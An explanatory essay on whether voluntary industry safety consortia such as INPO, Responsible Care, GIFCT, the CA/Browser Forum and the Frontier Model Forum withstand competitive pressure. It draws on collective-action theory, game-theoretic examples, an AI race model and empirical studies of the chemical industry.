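# Do voluntary industry safety consortia survive competitive pressure?

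## What safety consortia are and what it means for one to survive

A safety consortium is a body that competing companies join by choice to set safety rules, share safety information or run a common safety service. Chemical makers, nuclear utilities, social media companies, web-security firms and AI developers have all formed them. Members pay dues, but they usually lose more by keeping the rules, because a company that holds a product back for two more months of testing may lose customers to a rival that does not. Competitive pressure is the business a company expects to lose by keeping a safety commitment that a rival does not keep. People who study consortia disagree about what happens under that pressure. Some expect a consortium to fail unless it punishes members who break the rules. Others think a shared reputation and useful services keep members in, and a third group thinks consortia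 last only where a regulator backs them.

Most of the evidence comes from four organisations and one programme. US utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident to police safety at their own plants, as Camacho (2026) recounts in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. The programme, Responsible Care, is a code of environmental and safety practice that the US chemical industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched in 1989. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, traces it to public distrust of the industry, much of it caused by the deadly 1984 chemical release at Bhopal, India. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in June 2017 to stop terrorist and violent extremist material from spreading online. The CA/Browser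 Forum is a voluntary group of browser makers and companies that issue digital certificates, the files browsers use to check which website they have reached. The Frontier Model Forum dates from 2023 and deals with frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

Another consortium may follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies modelled it on FINRA, which oversees US brokers.

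### Lobby groups, standards bodies, regulators and company policies

Most associations of competitors exist for purposes other than safety. Nash describes two traditional functions of a US trade association: lobbying and legal action on members' behalf, and services such as training, market information and group discounts. Of the thousands of national associations, Nash found about seven with a code of environmental practice. A safety consortium differs from a lobby group in that it seeks changes from its own members rather than from government. One organisation can do both, as the American Chemistry Council does. The Frontier Model Forum is registered as a business league under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which allows it to lobby, but it undertakes not to in *Our mission*.

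The nuclear industry is a useful example because separate organisations do these jobs. According to INPO's *our Partners* page, the Nuclear Energy Institute is the industry's policy organisation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects plants and enforces the law, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited sells insurance. INPO sets operating standards and compares plants' performance.

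A technical standards body writes specifications that anyone may adopt. The CA/Browser Forum is a borderline case between such a body and a safety consortium, and the ConsortiumInfo entry *CA/Browser Forum* (2017) lists it among standard-setting organisations. Under the Forum's *Baseline Requirements For Publicly Trusted Certificates 1.0* (2011), nothing was mandatory for certificate issuers until the makers of browsers and similar software adopted and enforced it, so writing the standard was separate from enforcing it. The Forum still counts as a safety consortium because its rules concern security and its members include both the companies that must follow the rules and the companies that can enforce them.

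Unlike a consortium, a regulator has legal power over its industry. A nuclear operator must comply with the NRC but may decline to join INPO. In practice, their roles are less distinct. Jeff Place, an INPO executive vice president, calls the institute a "self-regulator" in Gallier's interview *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), and explains that it accredits utilities' training programmes under the NRC's yearly oversight. According to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*, US tax law treats INPO as a charity that "relieves the burden of government". Lad and Gupta's *Industry Self-Regulation* (1983) argues that industry rules may supplement or complement a government's, depending on the setting.

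The remaining type is a policy that a company adopts alone. In AI this is usually a safety framework, a company's published rules on which model capabilities require which safeguards. *Beyond Training* (2026) groups such frameworks with the Frontier Model Forum as industry self-regulation, and judges that the whole category yields "a floor that binds only the signatories". The two need to be separated when judging survival, because a company can rewrite its own framework without anyone else's agreement. They are still connected, because the Forum required each member to publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risk, according to a 2024 version of its *Membership* page. A member could weaken its guidelines and still meet that requirement.

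### Three senses of survival

A consortium survives in the plainest sense if the organisation still exists, with staff, a budget and meetings. It survives in a second sense if its members stay. It survives in the third and most demanding sense if its commitments still bind, meaning they make members take burdensome steps they would otherwise skip.

Suppose four delivery-drone makers form a safety council and agree to test every new model for sixty days before selling it. A fifth maker, outside the council, starts selling after twenty days of tests and wins two large contracts. The members then amend their rule to require testing appropriate to the risk. Two years later, the council has a director and a yearly conference, and all four founders still pay dues, but each tests for only twenty days. The organisation has survived without its sixty-day commitment, which no member ever broke.

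Nash cites a real code worded that loosely. The American Chemistry Council's code on distribution called for measures "appropriate to the risk level" and left each company to judge what that meant.

Membership counts can also mislead in the other direction, because companies may leave when a commitment begins to bind. Nash writes that some companies reportedly resigned after the council's board began contacting those whose Responsible Care programmes lagged, and membership fell a little as a result. Which companies leave also matters. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, sorts companies by whether they belong to a programme and whether they do the work. Leaders do both, laggards belong without doing the work, free riders do neither, and loners do the work without belonging. Lenox thought that Responsible Care would probably have collapsed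 without leaders such as Dow and DuPont, but that the absence of small free riders did it little harm.

A consortium can also come to cover less of its industry without losing any members, if new companies enter the industry and don't join. Every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, Camacho reports, but in April 2026 only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers.

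Whether a commitment binds is the hardest of these to observe. Members will all keep a rule when they have nothing to gain by breaking it, so the best evidence comes from cases where a member did have something to gain. The Frontier Model Forum's 2024 criteria, for example, required applicants to show that they had safety reviews which "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment". A company can prove on paper that it has such a process, but only a launch it held back despite losing sales would show that the process binds.

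### Free riding, adverse selection and moral hazard

Economists have names for three ways a voluntary body can weaken from within or be undercut from outside. All three arise because companies in an industry share a reputation, so one company's accident can damage the standing of the rest. Lenox notes that after Bhopal, investors marked down the shares of other chemical companies as well as those of Union Carbide, the company responsible. Outsiders could not easily tell a careful producer from a careless one. Under those conditions, one company's spending on safety also earns goodwill for its rivals.

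Free riding means enjoying the benefit of others' safety efforts while doing less oneself. The fifth drone maker free rides when it sells to customers whom the council's tests have reassured about drones in general. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects the same in frontier AI, where a developer that cuts corners would leave its competitors to bear much of the damage to the industry's name. (Trout works for a company that insures AI products, and argues for compulsory insurance as a remedy.)

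Adverse selection occurs when poor performers join a body because membership hides how poor they are, as when the drone maker with the worst crash record applies to the council to get its badge. Lenox adds that joining also has a legal attraction, because a company that follows the same practices as its competitors can cite this in court as evidence that it was not wilfully negligent, even if its record is bad.

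Moral hazard occurs when members do less after joining because membership shields them from outside scrutiny. For example, a drone maker with a good record might lay off half its inspectors once buyers trust the membership badge and stop asking about them. The term comes from insurance, where it describes a company taking less care after passing its risk to an insurer, as Trout explains.

A consortium's membership can grow despite adverse selection or moral hazard, so a long list of members may be a symptom of either problem. Moral hazard can also occur without competition. The drone maker in the last example would have laid off its inspectors even if it had no rivals. Competitive pressure is therefore not necessarily the cause when a consortium weakens.

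### What else can look like competitive pressure

Four other causes can produce the same outward result, a company that leaves a consortium or loosens a promise.

| Cause | How it loosens a commitment | What would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker threat of regulation | Companies made promises to head off a law that no longer looks likely | Members loosen at about the same time after a political change, whatever their market position |
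| New owner | The buyer has other priorities and drops promises it inherited | One company changes soon after the sale while its rivals carry on |
| Cost cutting | A company short of money trims safety staff and dues | Departments unrelated to safety shrink as well |
| Litigation | Lawyers advise against promises that plaintiffs could cite, or against penalties that could breach antitrust law | The change follows a lawsuit or legal advice, and affects wording more than practice |

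The threat of regulation is companies' expectation that government will impose rules if they do not police themselves. It makes the record hardest to interpret, partly because it is such a common motive for founding a consortium. Lenox treats it as the most obvious pressure on companies to regulate themselves, and Nash suggests that industry codes serve mainly to deflect regulation. The threat also tends to change at the same time as competition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 study of AI governance, argues that one laboratory's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow. It also says that a presidential order of January 2025 revoked federal AI safety requirements. An AI company that relaxed a promise later in 2025 did so under both influences.

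The link between companies' voluntary commitments and the threat of regulation has since weakened somewhat. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills on frontier AI that were before the US Congress by December 2026. All three would set up a new regulator and let the government block dangerous models. If a company loosens its commitments while a law is becoming more likely, a fading threat of regulation can hardly be the reason.

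The other causes also overlap with competition, though less often. Twitter, a founder of GIFCT, got a new owner and became X. A change of policy there could reflect the owner's views, the company's finances or its rivals' conduct. A company may also change its mind about a danger. Trout imagines a founder who sincerely believes that the safety problem is solved, dismisses the warnings and releases the product. As more developers decide alone, it becomes more likely that at least one misjudges the danger, even if none is chasing market share.

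The order of events is the first thing to check. If competition caused a retreat, a rival's move or credible news of one should come before it. This check is better at ruling out causes than at proving one. A company can respond to a rival's launch that it expects before the launch happens, but a takeover that nobody foresaw cannot explain a rule that changed the year before.

Companies' stated reasons for a retreat need more caution, because executives may blame a rival to make it sound forced or cite new research to make it sound responsible. Reasons that a company wrote down before it had anything to excuse deserve more weight. Some AI companies' safety frameworks contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it. If a company later invokes the clause, the framework at least shows that it had already named competition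 as a trigger.

The best evidence probably comes from comparing members that face different amounts of competition. For example, one of the four drone makers might be the only supplier in its region. If it also drops to twenty days of testing, something other than lost sales is causing the cuts. If it alone keeps to sixty, the case for competitive pressure becomes much stronger, though a regional difference in regulation would still have to be ruled out.

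INPO's difficulty with new reactor companies illustrates these checks. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, told Camacho that businesses question anything that does not contribute directly to profit. When Gallier asked Place whether competition between developers was complicating matters, Place pointed to their wish to protect intellectual property. Aalo Atomics, one of the companies, instead told Camacho that it wanted to understand what oversight the NRC would create for very small reactors before committing to INPO's framework. The NRC was meanwhile planning fewer plant inspections, at the White House's direction.

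These companies never joined, so the order of events does little to explain why they stay out. Comparing them with TerraPower and X-energy is more informative. Both are also trying to bring new reactor designs to market, and both are in INPO's supplier programme, so competition among developers cannot by itself explain why others stay out. The companies in the federal pilot also had a reason to hurry besides competition, because President Trump had set a goal of sustained fission reactions by 4 July 2026.

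## The view that they fail without penalties

Economists who expect safety consortia to fail start from Olson's (1965) argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* that companies with a common interest often won't act on it, even if all of them are rational and agree about the goal. Such a group usually wants a collective good, which members enjoy whether or not they helped to provide it. An industry's good name is an example, so each company does best by free riding on the others' efforts to protect it. Olson concluded that a large group will not achieve its common goal unless somebody coerces its members or gives each of them a separate reason to contribute, which Olson called a selective incentive. Examples include training that only members can attend and explicit sanctions, meaning stated penalties for breaking the rules, such as fines, public naming or expulsion.

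Small groups can do better if they meet a condition Olson gave. Let V be the gain to the whole group, C the cost of the collective good and F the fraction of the gain that goes to one member. That member will pay the whole cost if F is greater than C/V. Suppose a crash-testing centre would cost the four drone makers in the safety council $6 million a year and bring their industry $20 million, so that C/V is 0.3. If the four are the same size, each gains $5 million and none will build the centre alone. If one of them has half the market, it gains $10 million and will build the centre even if the others pay nothing.

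Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Four equal makers form an "intermediate" group, in which nobody will pay alone but everybody notices when somebody stops paying. Olson thought such a group might or might not cooperate. In a "latent" group, one member's contribution is too small for any other to notice, and only selective incentives will get members to contribute. Even a privileged group tends to buy too little safety. The large drone maker gets only half the benefit of another test rig, so it will pay $1 million for one only if the rig brings the industry at least $2 million. The rest of the benefit goes to companies that contribute nothing, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

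Competition makes the problem harder. Olson noted that when companies agree to restrict output and keep prices up, a company that stays out can expand and take the sales the others give up, so the agreement usually needs every company in the market. A rule that delays product launches has the same weakness. A free rider can benefit from the industry's good reputation without reducing it for the others, but when a customer buys from the fifth drone maker, which launches after twenty days of tests, the council's members lose that sale.

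### What breaking a rule is worth

Companies in an industry deal with one another year after year, which gives them a reason to keep a costly rule. Suppose a company earns 10 a year if every company keeps a safety rule, and 14 in the year that it alone breaks it. The others then drop the rule too, and the company earns 6 every year after that. Let d be the weight it gives to next year's earnings, so that at d = 0.5 a dollar next year counts for half a dollar now. Keeping the rule is worth 10 + 10d + 10d² + …, or 10/(1 − d). Breaking it is worth 14 + 6d/(1 − d). Keeping the rule pays if d is at least (14 − 10)/(14 − 6), or 0.5.

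The numbers are illustrative, but changing them one at a time shows what puts a rule under strain.

| Change to the example | What it stands for | Lowest d at which keeping the rule pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | A moderate temptation that rivals discover within a year | 0.50 |
| The one-year gain rises from 14 to 22 | Stronger competition, with more customers to win by launching early | 0.75 |
| Cheating goes unseen for two years, at 14 a year | Poor monitoring | 0.71 |
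| Both of these together | Strong competition and poor monitoring | 0.87 |
| Earnings after the collapse are 9 instead of 6 | A rule that was worth little to the industry | 0.80 |

An ordinary company would pass all these tests. If it wants a return of 10 per cent a year, its d is about 0.91, and breaking the rule pays only if the one-year gain exceeds 50, or five years' normal earnings. The argument that consortia fail without penalties therefore depends on an unusually large gain or an unusually short horizon. A start-up with money for one more year has a short horizon, as does a company that expects the rule to lapse anyway. If that company thinks the rule has a 50 per cent chance of lapsing each year, its effective d falls to about 0.45, and breaking the rule pays even in the mildest version of the example.

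An explicit sanction can make up for impatience. A fine of 8 in the year of the breach would cancel the rise from 14 to 22 and bring the threshold back to 0.5. With a fine of 12, a member would gain nothing from a breach at any value of d.

Without a fine, the only punishment in the example is the collapse of the rule. The companies that kept the rule have to carry out that punishment themselves, and it hurts them as well as the company that broke it. The economic historian Avner Greif examined a similar problem among medieval merchants in *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*. Rulers were tempted to rob foreign merchants or leave them unprotected. Once trade was large, a ruler lost little if one merchant stayed away, so merchants needed to stay away together. Around 1050, for example, the ruler of Sicily charged traders from the Maghribi group, who were Jewish, a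 10 per cent tariff instead of the 5 per cent specified by Islamic law. They sent their goods to Tunisia, and after a year the ruler removed the extra charge.

But an embargo also gives merchants a reason to break it. When most merchants stay away, the ruler gains more from each one who still comes, and so has good reason to treat them well. Greif concluded that an embargo could support trade at its most efficient level only if the merchants' guild could also punish members who broke it. Safety rules have the same problem, because the more faithfully its rivals hold their products back, the more customers a company can win by releasing its own.

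Other scholars have challenged both the theory and the history. In *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade*, von der Fehr and Harbord (2011) reworked the guilds' strategies and found that a guild had to be able to restrict its membership but didn't need a way to punish members. The need for internal penalties is thus a result of Greif's model, and other reasonable assumptions remove it. On the history, Edwards and Ogilvie argue in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* that no document shows the Maghribi traders acting as a coalition that ostracised cheats, and that the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with their agents. Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* that less than one per cent of the surviving documents' content concerns legal activity of any kind.

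### Membership as a smoke screen and as insurance

Olson's free rider does harm by staying outside the group or contributing too little. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox describe a poor performer that joins because membership is useful to it. Without a common code, companies would respond to public pressure in different ways, which would help outsiders tell which ones were serious. A common code makes the companies look alike, an effect King and Lenox call a smoke screen.

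Membership that hides poor performance also works as insurance, because a company can defend itself after an accident by pointing to the code. The companies most likely to need that defence are those with the worst records or the most dangerous processes, so the insurance leads to adverse selection, and then to moral hazard once those companies have joined and face less pressure. This argument depends on outsiders being unable to see how members perform, because membership would give a careless company little protection if they could.

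The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme allowed companies to use membership as a smoke screen. Its codes required certain activities but not specific results. King and Lenox note, for instance, that a member could pursue the required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less office paper. The trade association could expel a company for persistent failure, but had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". King and Lenox found that members cut their toxic emissions no faster than other chemical companies.

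They also suggest why a consortium built on reputation may be weaker than one that protects a physical resource. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish run out. Responsible Care, by contrast, responded to public distrust, which an association can reduce by changing opinion as well as by cutting pollution.

King and Lenox propose that "informed outsiders" should impose the sanctions. Antitrust law often limits the penalties that competitors may agree to impose on one another, and a company that helps to judge its rivals may use that power to hurt them. A regulator or an independent auditor has less reason to do that, but it must be able to find out what members do. Lenox later reported a comparison of four trade-association programmes. Those that had avoided attracting heavier polluters had a history of expelling members, and the less successful ones did not.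 This is consistent with the view that programmes need penalties, but four programmes are too few to rule out other explanations.

### A race with one winner

Repeated dealings restrain a company only if it expects them to continue. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a one-time contest in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, picked at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

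A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The simplest version assumes that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Each of n teams then has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each extra win is worth s × e. But it also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity therefore reduces safety. When skill hardly matters (μ close to 0), teams take almost no precautions.

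Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
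| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

The researchers were surprised to find that knowing more about capabilities can make teams less safe. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its own precautions. In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. More knowledge and more teams usually raise the risk, but there are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. With two teams, and both the importance of skill (μ) and enmity (e) at 0.5, the risk is 67 per cent when teams know everyone's capability and 78 per cent when they know only their own. Extra teams can also make the race slightly safer when each knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because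 only weak teams gamble and they seldom win against many rivals. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five.

The model has no consortium or penalties and describes what teams do if each simply responds to the others. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements, shared projects or mergers could make the outcome safer. The model's relevance to AI companies depends largely on whether their contest has a single finish. If one product decides the contest, nobody can punish the winner afterwards, so d is effectively zero. If companies release a long series of AI models and the lead changes hands, each can respond to a rival's lapse at the next release, and the yearly calculation describes them better.

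### Where the argument weakens

Olson's pessimism was about large groups, and most safety consortia in technology have few leading members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that when a group has only two members and they can coordinate, neither can free ride unless the other is in effect an altruist. Olson's encyclopedia entry *collective action* (2008) says that small groups can usually bargain their way to cooperation, given time. Pamela Oliver, however, argues in *paradox of group size* that the evidence contradicts Olson's theory about size, and that larger groups have more resources and more potential contributors. King and Lenox say that the many tests of Olson's theory have produced conflicting results. The number of members is therefore weak evidence about whether a consortium will last.

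Frequent contact helps if members use it to detect breaches sooner. In the yearly example, discovering a breach after six months instead of a year lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. Members don't all have to watch one another. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, argue that reputation can keep traders honest if they know how others have behaved, and that an institution can make this work with far less information than each trader would otherwise need. A consortium could do the same by reporting who has kept the rules, and publishing the reports would also remove King and Lenox's smoke screen.

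Members of a consortium need to know about each other's safety conduct, which is different from the knowledge of rivals' capabilities that is dangerous in the race model. A body could make cheating easier to catch by confirming whether each member had completed its tests, without revealing how advanced their products were and therefore how close the race was.

Some companies also have their own reasons to be careful. King and Lenox suggest that a company like DuPont, with so much at stake in the chemical industry's reputation, may gain from joining regardless of what others do. In the yearly example, a company that expects to lose 4 to accidents from a careless launch has nothing to gain from breaking the rule for 14. If competition raises the 14 to 22, the company is still tempted, and the threshold is 0.67. The teams in the race model also care about safety, since a disaster is the worst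 outcome for each of them, but they still cut precautions unless enmity is low enough or skill matters enough.

Penalties work only if members value belonging to the consortium. Lenox observes that a company can escape punishment by leaving a voluntary programme. A member will therefore not pay a fine larger than its membership is worth, and expulsion will not deter a company that gets nothing from belonging.

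### What the view predicts

If King and Lenox are right, Responsible Care should have done little for members' safety until it had outside checks and a credible threat of expulsion. Social media companies should be able to stay in GIFCT while doing less, particularly in work that outsiders cannot measure. Rules on web certificates should hold much better, because a browser maker can refuse a careless issuer's certificates, which takes away its business. The nuclear operators' institute has lasted without such power over its members, but King and Lenox attribute its success partly to the regulator behind it.

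The prediction for frontier AI is less definite. The leading companies are few enough to form one of Olson's intermediate groups, where cooperation is possible but not assured. Competition could still end this cooperation if the gain from an early release is very large, or if companies believe that the first to reach some level of capability will keep its lead permanently. Companies would then be likely to weaken promises that carry no penalties when a rival comes close, starting with those that outsiders cannot check. The strongest evidence against the view would be a company that repeatedly gave up large sales to follow a shared rule it could have broken without being detected or punished.

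## The view that shared reputation and services keep members in

Olson expected companies to let others pay for a common good unless somebody coerced or rewarded them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied people who share a resource, such as fishers in a bay or farmers on an irrigation canal. Each gains by taking a little extra, but if all of them do so, the fish or the water runs out. Ostrom found places where the users had prevented this with rules they wrote and policed themselves, although many scholars had thought that only a government or a private owner could do so. Some scholars argue that companies can protect a shared reputation in much the same way, even if their consortium has no strong penalties.

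### The conditions Ostrom found

Ostrom first looked for particular rules that all the successful groups used and found none, but the groups did share more general features. Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) lists eight features of lasting arrangements, which *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources* summarises. The right-hand column applies them to the drone makers' safety council.

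| Ostrom's condition | What it could mean for the drone council |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows the limits of the resource and who may use it | The council knows which companies' crashes could damage its members' name |
| Costs are in proportion to benefits, and rules suit local conditions | Larger makers pay higher dues, and tests suit the type of drone |
| Most of those who live under the rules can help change them | Every member votes on the tests |
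| Monitors are users themselves or answer to them | Inspectors who answer to the members check test records |
| Penalties start low and rise with the seriousness of the breach | A first lapse brings a warning and a later one a suspension |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | A small panel decides whether a disputed test counts |
| The government lets users make their own rules | Antitrust authorities accept the agreement |
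| Large systems have several layers of organisation | Regional groups work under a national council |

*A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management* (2010) compared these conditions with the results of 91 later studies and found good support for them. Who makes the rules also seems to matter. People are more likely to break rules that outsiders or a few powerful insiders have imposed, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on Ostrom's work.

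Ostrom's list includes both monitoring and penalties, so her work gives little support to the idea that a consortium with neither will survive. But the penalties could be mild. In the earlier calculation of what breaking a rule is worth, one breach ended the rule for good, and Ostrom found no group of users that punished a breach that way.

Laboratory experiments by Ostrom and colleagues gave a similar result. Groups of eight people repeatedly decided how much to invest in a shared resource that paid less as they used it more. They overused it badly when they couldn't talk, but once they could talk face to face, they often kept promises that nobody could enforce, and their joint earnings rose substantially. The groups that did best also chose to set up a system of fines, and earned about 90 per cent of the maximum.

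### An industry's name as a common resource

Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, argue that chemical companies' shared reputation is a common resource, much like a shared fishing ground. King had earlier studied Responsible Care with Lenox.

Harm can spread from one company to another when outsiders cannot tell companies apart or find it easier to treat them all alike. The US government, for example, could not establish which chemical companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Investors also react to mistakes by a company's rivals. Barnett and King cite a study of car recalls in which, when Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company making the recall.

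In the early 1980s, Dow Canada surveyed people at different distances from its plants (Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, *Responsible Care*, 2004). Those within six kilometres had opinions about Dow itself. Farther away, people's view of Dow depended on their view of the chemical industry, so Dow could not repair its reputation there just by running its own plants well. Dow and other members of the Canadian trade association later developed the first Responsible Care programme, which the US association then adopted.

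Fishers can keep a stranger's boat out of their bay, but the drone council can't protect its members' reputation in the same way, because a crash by a fifth maker could still frighten their customers. A consortium will therefore find it difficult to meet Ostrom's first condition unless it includes nearly every company whose accidents would make the news.

### Share prices after chemical accidents

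Barnett and King tested their theory on 735 companies with chemical operations in the United States between 1980 and 2000. They found 359 possible accidents in a newspaper search and kept 92, leaving out those that injured nobody, those that coincided with other important company news, and Bhopal, because it was so extreme.

The study used roughly the previous year of trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the stock market. It then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern over the five days after an accident. A fall suggests that investors expected lower profits, perhaps because of new regulation or lost customers. The companies responsible for the accidents lost about 1 per cent of their value on average.

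Before Bhopal, an average accident at one company cost others in the same branch of the industry about 0.3 per cent of their share value. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 per cent. After the programme began, it was negligible.

That last change could have had other causes, such as investors forgetting Bhopal or growing used to reading about chemical spills. Barnett and King added the time since Bhopal to their analysis and found that it explained little. Their comparison of members and non-members is more persuasive. Before Responsible Care, an accident at a member of the trade association cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Their estimates imply that under the programme it cost about 0.3 points less than one at a non-member. Fading memories should have softened the reaction to all accidents, but most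 of the improvement followed accidents at members.

However, when another company's plant exploded, members' shares did no better than those of non-members. Barnett and King compare members to neighbours who fence in their own cattle. Each member limited the damage that its accidents did to the rest of the industry, including companies that had never joined.

Barnett and King think communication probably explains the change in share prices. Responsible Care told companies to inform local people about the risks of their plants, so that a later accident would be less of a surprise. It also helped companies respond together when something went wrong. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said afterwards that its openness had eased earlier fears but had not removed all scepticism. Barnett and King did not measure how much members communicated, so this explanation is less certain than the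 change in share prices itself. They take no position on whether losses of this size were enough to make companies create the programme, but they think fear of a much larger accident was part of the reason.

### Why pay for a benefit that everyone gets?

If non-members gain as much as members, a company should prefer to stay outside and save the dues. Lenox (2006), in *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, used ten years of data on the chemical industry to examine why companies join anyway. The evidence fitted the explanation that they join to sustain a programme that helps the whole industry, rather than to get a benefit that only participants receive.

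This can be rational even for a selfish company, because a free rider gains only if the programme continues without it. Suppose the drone council is worth $5 million a year to each of the four makers, costs each member $2 million a year, and collapses if it has fewer than three members. If all four belong, any one can leave and save $2 million. Once one has left, each of the other three knows that leaving would end the council and lose it $5 million to save $2 million, so all three stay while the fourth free rides. Lenox's earlier account of Responsible Care, with its large leaders and small free riders, fits this pattern.

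The arrangement is stable only while those figures hold. If a rival's early launches raise the cost of the council's testing rule from $2 million to $6 million, all three remaining members would be better off letting the council collapse.

Members of Responsible Care received at least one benefit that non-members did not. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) examines inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety. It focuses on planned inspections, because the other kinds respond to something that has happened at the plant. Members had fewer planned inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, but they were no less likely to be inspected overall.

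Inspections might influence which companies join, rather than membership influencing inspections. Li and Khanna used a statistical correction for this, described in an earlier version of the paper, *Does Voluntary Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (2016). Their result doesn't contradict Lenox's, since a company may join to protect the industry and then find that inspectors visit less often. It does make moral hazard more of a concern, though. Fewer planned visits are a sensible reward if members are safer, but they remove a check on members that are not.

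Membership can also carry legal risks. Moffet and colleagues write that several Canadian companies at first hesitated to sign the programme's statement of principles because their lawyers feared that, after an accident, a judge might use it as the standard of care the company should have met. A plaintiff could use the statement to help sue a company that ignored it, although it also helps a company with good records defend itself.

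### Shaming, new norms and copying

Protecting the industry's reputation gives companies a reason to belong to a consortium, but the consortium also has to get its members to do the safety work. King and Lenox describe three informal forces that might persuade members to do it without fines or expulsions, although their results led them to doubt that these forces are enough.

The first force is shame. At a closed meeting of chief executives, an association can show how far each company has got in implementing the code, which embarrasses those furthest behind. The US chemical association considered this its most effective form of pressure. Its members met thousands of times a year, and the meetings helped leading companies identify the laggards and negotiate improvements with them.

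A code can also change what managers regard as their job. Chemical companies traditionally took responsibility for what happened inside the plant fence. Responsible Care members were expected to consider a product's whole life, from manufacture to disposal, and to listen to the people who lived nearby. Managers who come to believe in these norms may follow them even when nobody is checking. Of the three forces, only this one could by itself lead a company to give up sales it could safely make.

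Copying is the least demanding of the three. Each of the US programme's codes lists about 15 practices, and companies learned from one another what worked at the association's workshops. Copying spreads practices that also save companies money, such as a process that wastes less solvent. It doesn't get companies to follow a rule that loses them customers, because they still have a reason to break the rule even when they understand it.

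Canada's programme used all three. Moffet and colleagues describe regional "leadership groups" in which companies shared information and put pressure on those that had fallen behind, along with training workshops and guides to the codes. The association raised its dues substantially to pay for this, yet an official there could name only two companies that had left because of the programme by 1998. The association had asked one to leave for not doing the required public outreach, and the other disagreed with the programme's advertising.

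That record is encouraging, but the Canadian association backed informal pressure with formal requirements. It made commitment to the programme a condition of membership in 1984 and introduced outside verification ten years later. Many small chemical producers, for whom such programmes cost proportionally more, belonged to a different association, so they never had to decide whether to leave.

### Services that only members can use

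Services reserved for members are what Olson called a selective incentive, and they can keep a company in a consortium even if it cares nothing for the industry's reputation. The nuclear operators' institute gives its members comparisons of plant performance, and GIFCT has a shared database for recognising known terrorist material. In Responsible Care, large chemical companies helped smaller ones prepare for and respond to emergencies.

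Many such services improve as more companies join. If the four drone makers pool their near-miss reports, each learns about faults it has not yet seen in its own machines. A company that leaves loses the other three makers' reports, while each company that stays loses only one maker's. This makes a large group more stable than a small one, but each departure makes the service less valuable.

A useful service keeps members in the organisation but does not necessarily make them follow its rules. Suppose access to the reports is worth $3 million a year to each drone maker and dues are $1 million, so membership is worth a net $2 million. Competition then raises the cost of the sixty-day testing rule to $5 million a year in lost sales. If the council ignores breaches, a member can test for only twenty days and keep using the reports. If it expels companies that break the rule, a member still loses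 less by being expelled than by complying. The service would be enough to make members comply only if the rule cost them less than $2 million a year and the council would expel those that broke it.

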